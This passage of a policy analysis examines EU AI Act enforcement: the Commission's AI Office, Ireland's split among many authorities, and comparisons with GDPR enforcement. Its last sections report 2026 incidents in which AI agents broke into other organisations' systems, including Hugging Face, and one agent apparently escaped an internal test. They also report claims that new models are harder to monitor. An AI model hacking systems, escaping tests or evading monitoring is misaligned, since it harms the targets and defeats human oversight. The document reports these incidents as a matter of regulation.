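The office will also have a sandbox. As long as the office only coordinates, this could spare the other regulators from diverting their enforcement staff to sandbox work. If the office becomes a market surveillance authority, it will need to keep the sandbox separate from enforcement, as Shrishak proposed in 2024.

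### The AI Office in Brussels

The AI Office is formally less independent than its Irish counterpart. It is part of the Commission and has no legal identity of its own, and the independence requirement in Article 70(1) applies only to national authorities. BEUC's test, that no government should be able to instruct the regulator, would be hard to apply to an office whose political leaders also make EU policy on AI.

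Shrishak has published little on this question. The closest statements concern the AI Office's outside advisers. ICCL's page of Shrishak's work, *Kris Shrishak*, lists a November 2024 submission on the scientific panel, which refers to an earlier letter on the need to avoid conflicts of interest. The Irish proposal for a pool of outside experts stems from the same concern. In 2022, Shrishak and Ryan mentioned the European AI Board as a possible host for their central pool of enforcement expertise, which would have placed it closer to the member states than to the Commission.

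The Commission has at least two interests that could conflict with strict enforcement. It promotes AI investment, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion programme in February 2025. About €50 billion was to come from the Commission and probably the member states, and the rest from private investors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Private investors are steering Europe’s AI race*. The AI Office shares this role, as the European Commission lists promoting an "innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI" among its tasks. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, and its trade department had already helped to narrow regulators' access to source code. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that large fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. A fine under the AI Act could therefore harm the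 EU in trade negotiations.

Some of these interests favour strict enforcement. McNeil described the AI Office's new team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition, and an American company might reasonably suspect the Commission of using the law to help European competitors. Despite its mixed interests, the Commission fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before enforcement of the AI Act began. This suggests that it can withstand outside pressure, but an independent agency would have fewer reasons to delay a case during trade negotiations.

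The AI Office is far better staffed than the Irish bodies. In mid-2026, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. The total includes units that support research and innovation, so it is not a count of the people enforcing the law. The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people in July 2026, which may be a different count of the same safety unit.

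The AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies when enforcement began, according to McNeil. If they all came on top of the 140, the total would be close to 180. Earlier, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* had reported a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and an EU sandbox. Some of the new staff will therefore be needed for the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus placed under the AI Office, not for supervising models. Recruitment has been difficult, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported, though the office has attracted some strong researchers, including Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

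Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups told the Commission in May 2026 that the AI Office's resources did not appear to match its future tasks. An article in European Business Review had earlier criticised the Commission for assigning only a small team to the code of practice for general-purpose models. Neither criticism shows how many staff the AI Office needs. That depends on whether it mainly reads companies' documents or tests their models itself, and it can hire outside experts for the testing.

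Before August 2026, the AI Office had difficulties with access to models as well as with staffing. According to The Next Web, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. When concerns were raised about capacity, Virkkunen replied partly that the office would soon be able to insist on access. Now that it can, observers can judge its staff by how many models they test and how well they test them.

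## Whether divided responsibility repeats the problems of GDPR enforcement

ICCL warned in its 2022 letter that the AI Act would repeat many of the problems of GDPR enforcement. But the two laws divide enforcement differently. The GDPR gives each cross-border case to one national regulator, while the AI Act leaves most cases open to regulators in all 27 member states and reserves some of the largest for the European Commission.

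### How the largest GDPR cases came to Ireland

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most cases against them.

Suppose someone in Austria objects to how Facebook uses their data. The Austrian regulator can accept the complaint, but it passes the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which investigates and writes a draft decision. Regulators in the other affected countries then have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which consists of the national regulators, makes a binding decision. Delays usually arose before the draft was written, because the GDPR set no fixed deadline for it. Until the Irish regulator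 produced a draft, the others had nothing to object to. They could take urgent measures in their own countries, but normally for no more than three months.

The 2022 letter cited *Europe's Enforcement Paralysis*, a 2021 ICCL report by Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner, who found that 98% of the 164 significant cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved three years after the GDPR took effect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission rejected this as a measure of its work. It said it had concluded most of the cross-border complaints it led, often by getting the company and the complainant to agree, and that large inquiries needed procedures that would survive a challenge in court. Both accounts can be true, because a settlement may get one person's data deleted without establishing whether the company handles other people's data lawfully.

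The Data Protection Commission has since imposed some of the largest fines under the GDPR, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 and €530 million on TikTok in 2025. Its fines total more than €4 billion, so the criticism that it does not punish large companies is no longer fair. But other regulators deserve some of the credit, since the European Data Protection Board made it impose the €1.2 billion fine after it had proposed none. By early 2026 the Data Protection Commission had collected only about €20 million of the total, largely because an Irish court must confirm each fine and companies can delay this by appealing.

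The fines did not change Shrishak's view. ICCL's 2024 submission still called Irish enforcement of the GDPR "lethargic" and said that Ireland was losing its credibility as a technology regulator as a result. The submission cited an article in which Ryan warned readers not to be fooled by Meta's fine.

Slow collection of fines could easily recur under the AI Act. In most Irish cases, an independent adjudicator will decide whether a company broke the law, and any fine will take effect only once the High Court confirms it, according to the law firm William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026). This protects companies against arbitrary fines but also gives them another chance to delay. The AI Office in Brussels should have less trouble, because companies that appeal against a European Commission fine usually have to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

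### Whether one state can block a case under the AI Act

The AI Act has no lead regulator for the AI systems that national authorities supervise. Article 79 lets a market surveillance authority act against a system available in its own country, wherever the provider is based.

Suppose a company in Dublin sells a hiring tool to French employers and the French authority finds that the tool breaks the rules. The authority can order the company to fix it and, if the company does not, restrict or ban it in France. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days for a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the law treats the French measure as justified and the other countries must restrict the tool too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

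Under the GDPR, a lead regulator could hold up a case by doing nothing. A regulator cannot block another country's measure this way under Article 79 of the AI Act, because its inaction allows the measure to extend across the EU. Ireland could object to the French ban, but the European Commission would then have to decide by a deadline.

This also weakens one of the warnings in the 2022 letter. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU but can choose the country, and Shrishak and Ryan expected some providers to forum-shop by choosing one with a lax or under-resourced authority. Under the adopted Act, that authority does not have sole control over the provider's cases, so the provider could still face an investigation in any other member state where it sold its system.

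Where a provider is based still affects how easily authorities can gather evidence. A French inspector can buy a subscription to the hiring tool and test it from Paris, but cannot inspect the provider's Dublin office. The French authority needs help from an Irish one to do that, and the Irish authority could be slow to respond. So one state could still delay a case that depends on internal documents or interviews with staff, though it could not prevent a ban based on tests of the product.

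Without a lead regulator, there is also a risk that no authority starts a case. Each may reasonably expect the authority in the provider's home country to do so, since it is closest to the company. Several authorities might also investigate the same system and reach different conclusions. The Act partly allows for this by requiring an authority setting a fine to consider whether others have already fined the company for the same breach. An advantage of the GDPR's one-stop shop is that it is clear which regulator is responsible for a delay.

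### The Irish plan and the TikTok complaint

Responsibility can also be unclear within a single country. In the 2024 submission, Shrishak proposed that existing regulators remain responsible for products, and that a central authority oversee the prohibited practices and the high-risk uses in Annex III, except in finance and in sectors that already had a market surveillance authority. Shrishak also wanted the law to let all these bodies share information about cases. The submission proposed an advisory forum for civil society groups, trade unions and people affected by AI, such as teachers, artists and actors.

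Shrishak suggested the Data Protection Commission as the central authority, although the same submission criticised its record. The two positions can partly be reconciled, because ICCL thought the regulator had the relevant expertise, and under the AI Act it would not have had the power to hold up other countries' cases. But the proposal depended on a change in the regulator's culture, which new duties would not guarantee.

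The government spread the work more widely, naming eight bodies in March 2025 that included the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the regulators for railways, medical products and workplace safety. It deferred the choice of a coordinating body. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, said that using existing authorities would make compliance easier for businesses (Law Society Gazette, *Eight bodies named to enforce EU's AI Act*, 2025).

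Shrishak's letter about TikTok followed on 3 July 2025, a month before the deadline for designating authorities. ICCL believed that TikTok's recommender systems, which choose the videos each user sees, breached two of the Act's prohibitions, one on harmful manipulation or deception and one on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. The government did not say in its list which of the eight bodies would enforce either prohibition.

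The regulations that the minister signed three weeks later, the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book, 2025), did not settle the matter, because they do not designate anyone for the prohibitions in general. The designations cover regulated products, financial services, and sensitive public uses such as policing, border control and the courts. The Central Bank is designated for financial services and the Data Protection Commission for the sensitive public uses.

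By September the government's list had grown to fifteen authorities, including the media regulator, the Workplace Relations Commission and the Health Service Executive, which runs public healthcare. In *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025), the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said that Ireland was among the first six member states to designate its authorities. This is to the government's credit, since many countries had done less, but the announcement listed the fifteen bodies without dividing the prohibitions among them.

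The letter exaggerated the effect of the gap in one respect. The right to complain under Article 85 did not apply until August 2026, so naming an authority in July 2025 would have given ICCL somewhere to send its evidence but no right under the AI Act to have the complaint considered. The gap still mattered because the prohibitions had applied since February, and people who believed a company was breaking them had no Irish regulator to tell. With a GDPR complaint about TikTok, it would have been clear which regulator to contact.

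It is unclear whether ICCL ever filed the complaint, either in Ireland or, since August 2026, with the AI Office in Brussels.

The 2026 Irish law added a coordinator, the AI Office of Ireland, and let the market surveillance authorities receive complaints. William Fry pointed out that the government had made the office Ireland's single point of contact for the AI Act, although Article 70(2) reserves that role for a market surveillance authority and the law did not make the office one. The government later designated more authorities through the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). The department's notice describes them only as "further bodies", so someone deciding where to complain cannot learn from it which authorities were added.

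### Specialist regulators or a single authority

The argument for dividing responsibility among existing regulators is that they already know their sectors, while a new AI authority would have to build up that knowledge for medicine, banking, transport and everything else. Companies can also keep dealing with a regulator they know. These advantages are greatest for products, where Shrishak also favoured existing regulators. They are smaller for a prohibition on manipulation, which is not confined to one sector and could apply to a game, a shopping site or a chatbot.

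Króliński explains that Poland's government reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that AI specialists were too scarce for every regulator to hire its own, and that public bodies would compete for the same few people. It therefore planned a single commission, with members from the competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms authorities to supply some of the sector knowledge it would otherwise lack. Lithuania was the only other country with a single market surveillance authority, while France planned to involve 14 bodies.

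Shrishak's proposal falls between these models. It would have concentrated technical experts in one authority and let the sector regulators borrow them, which answers most of the Polish argument about scarcity. The AI Office of Ireland could provide something similar, but it lacks the single mandate over prohibitions that Shrishak wanted for the central authority.

Many countries had not settled on any model months after the EU's deadline. By Króliński's count, only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities by early 2026, and another ten were in the process. In the other eight, a complainant could not identify even a proposed regulator. The problem ICCL described in Ireland was therefore common, and it was worse in some other countries.

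### The cases that moved to Brussels

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been "exclusively competent" for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and for most systems that companies build on their own group's general-purpose models.

ChatGPT is one of these, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model underneath it. But the text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves several kinds of system under national supervision even when one company makes both the system and the model:

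- AI related to regulated products, such as medical devices
- AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice
- AI provided by police forces, border authorities and certain financial institutions

The biggest companies come under the AI Office wherever they have their European headquarters, which largely removes forum-shopping. But this arrangement also brings back a single gatekeeper. A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of a breach must send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office must explain any refusal and reply within four months, a stricter requirement than the GDPR originally placed on a lead regulator. If it refuses, the national authorities have no equivalent of the European Data Protection Board through which to overrule it.

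In the TikTok case, the European Commission may already hold relevant evidence, because it has been investigating the company under the Digital Services Act since 2024, partly over whether the app's design is addictive. But according to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, information obtained under the Digital Services Act or the AI Act can be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office may therefore have to ask TikTok again for documents that another part of the Commission already has.

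### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office faced its first test before it had its new powers. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that in July 2026 the European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, about hacking incidents involving their models. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

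On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name, had to explain how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the AI Office had been very cooperative before August and now expected companies to have their documentation ready.

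The European Commission then sharpened its public statements. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). He added that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. By mid-October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

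Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts AI developed solely for research before it reaches the market, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers an agent that escaped from an internal test. That argument would be weaker if the agent ran on a model already available in Europe. Cornelißen noted that the European Commission would not say which versions were available there.

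The purpose of the rules is also a good argument for applying them before a model is released. Providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of losing control of them, and that risk exists before release. Euractiv reported separately that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, which would make it more awkward for the company to argue that the Act did not apply.

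In November, the European Commission asked both companies for more details, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office sent formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. This is weak evidence that it will finish cases sooner than the Data Protection Commission, which opened inquiries within months of the GDPR taking effect in May 2018 but did not fine a large technology company until December 2020.

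In an open letter, also summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to make sure that the AI Office follows up the requests with evaluations of the models and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers tell it about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the developers' own declarations.
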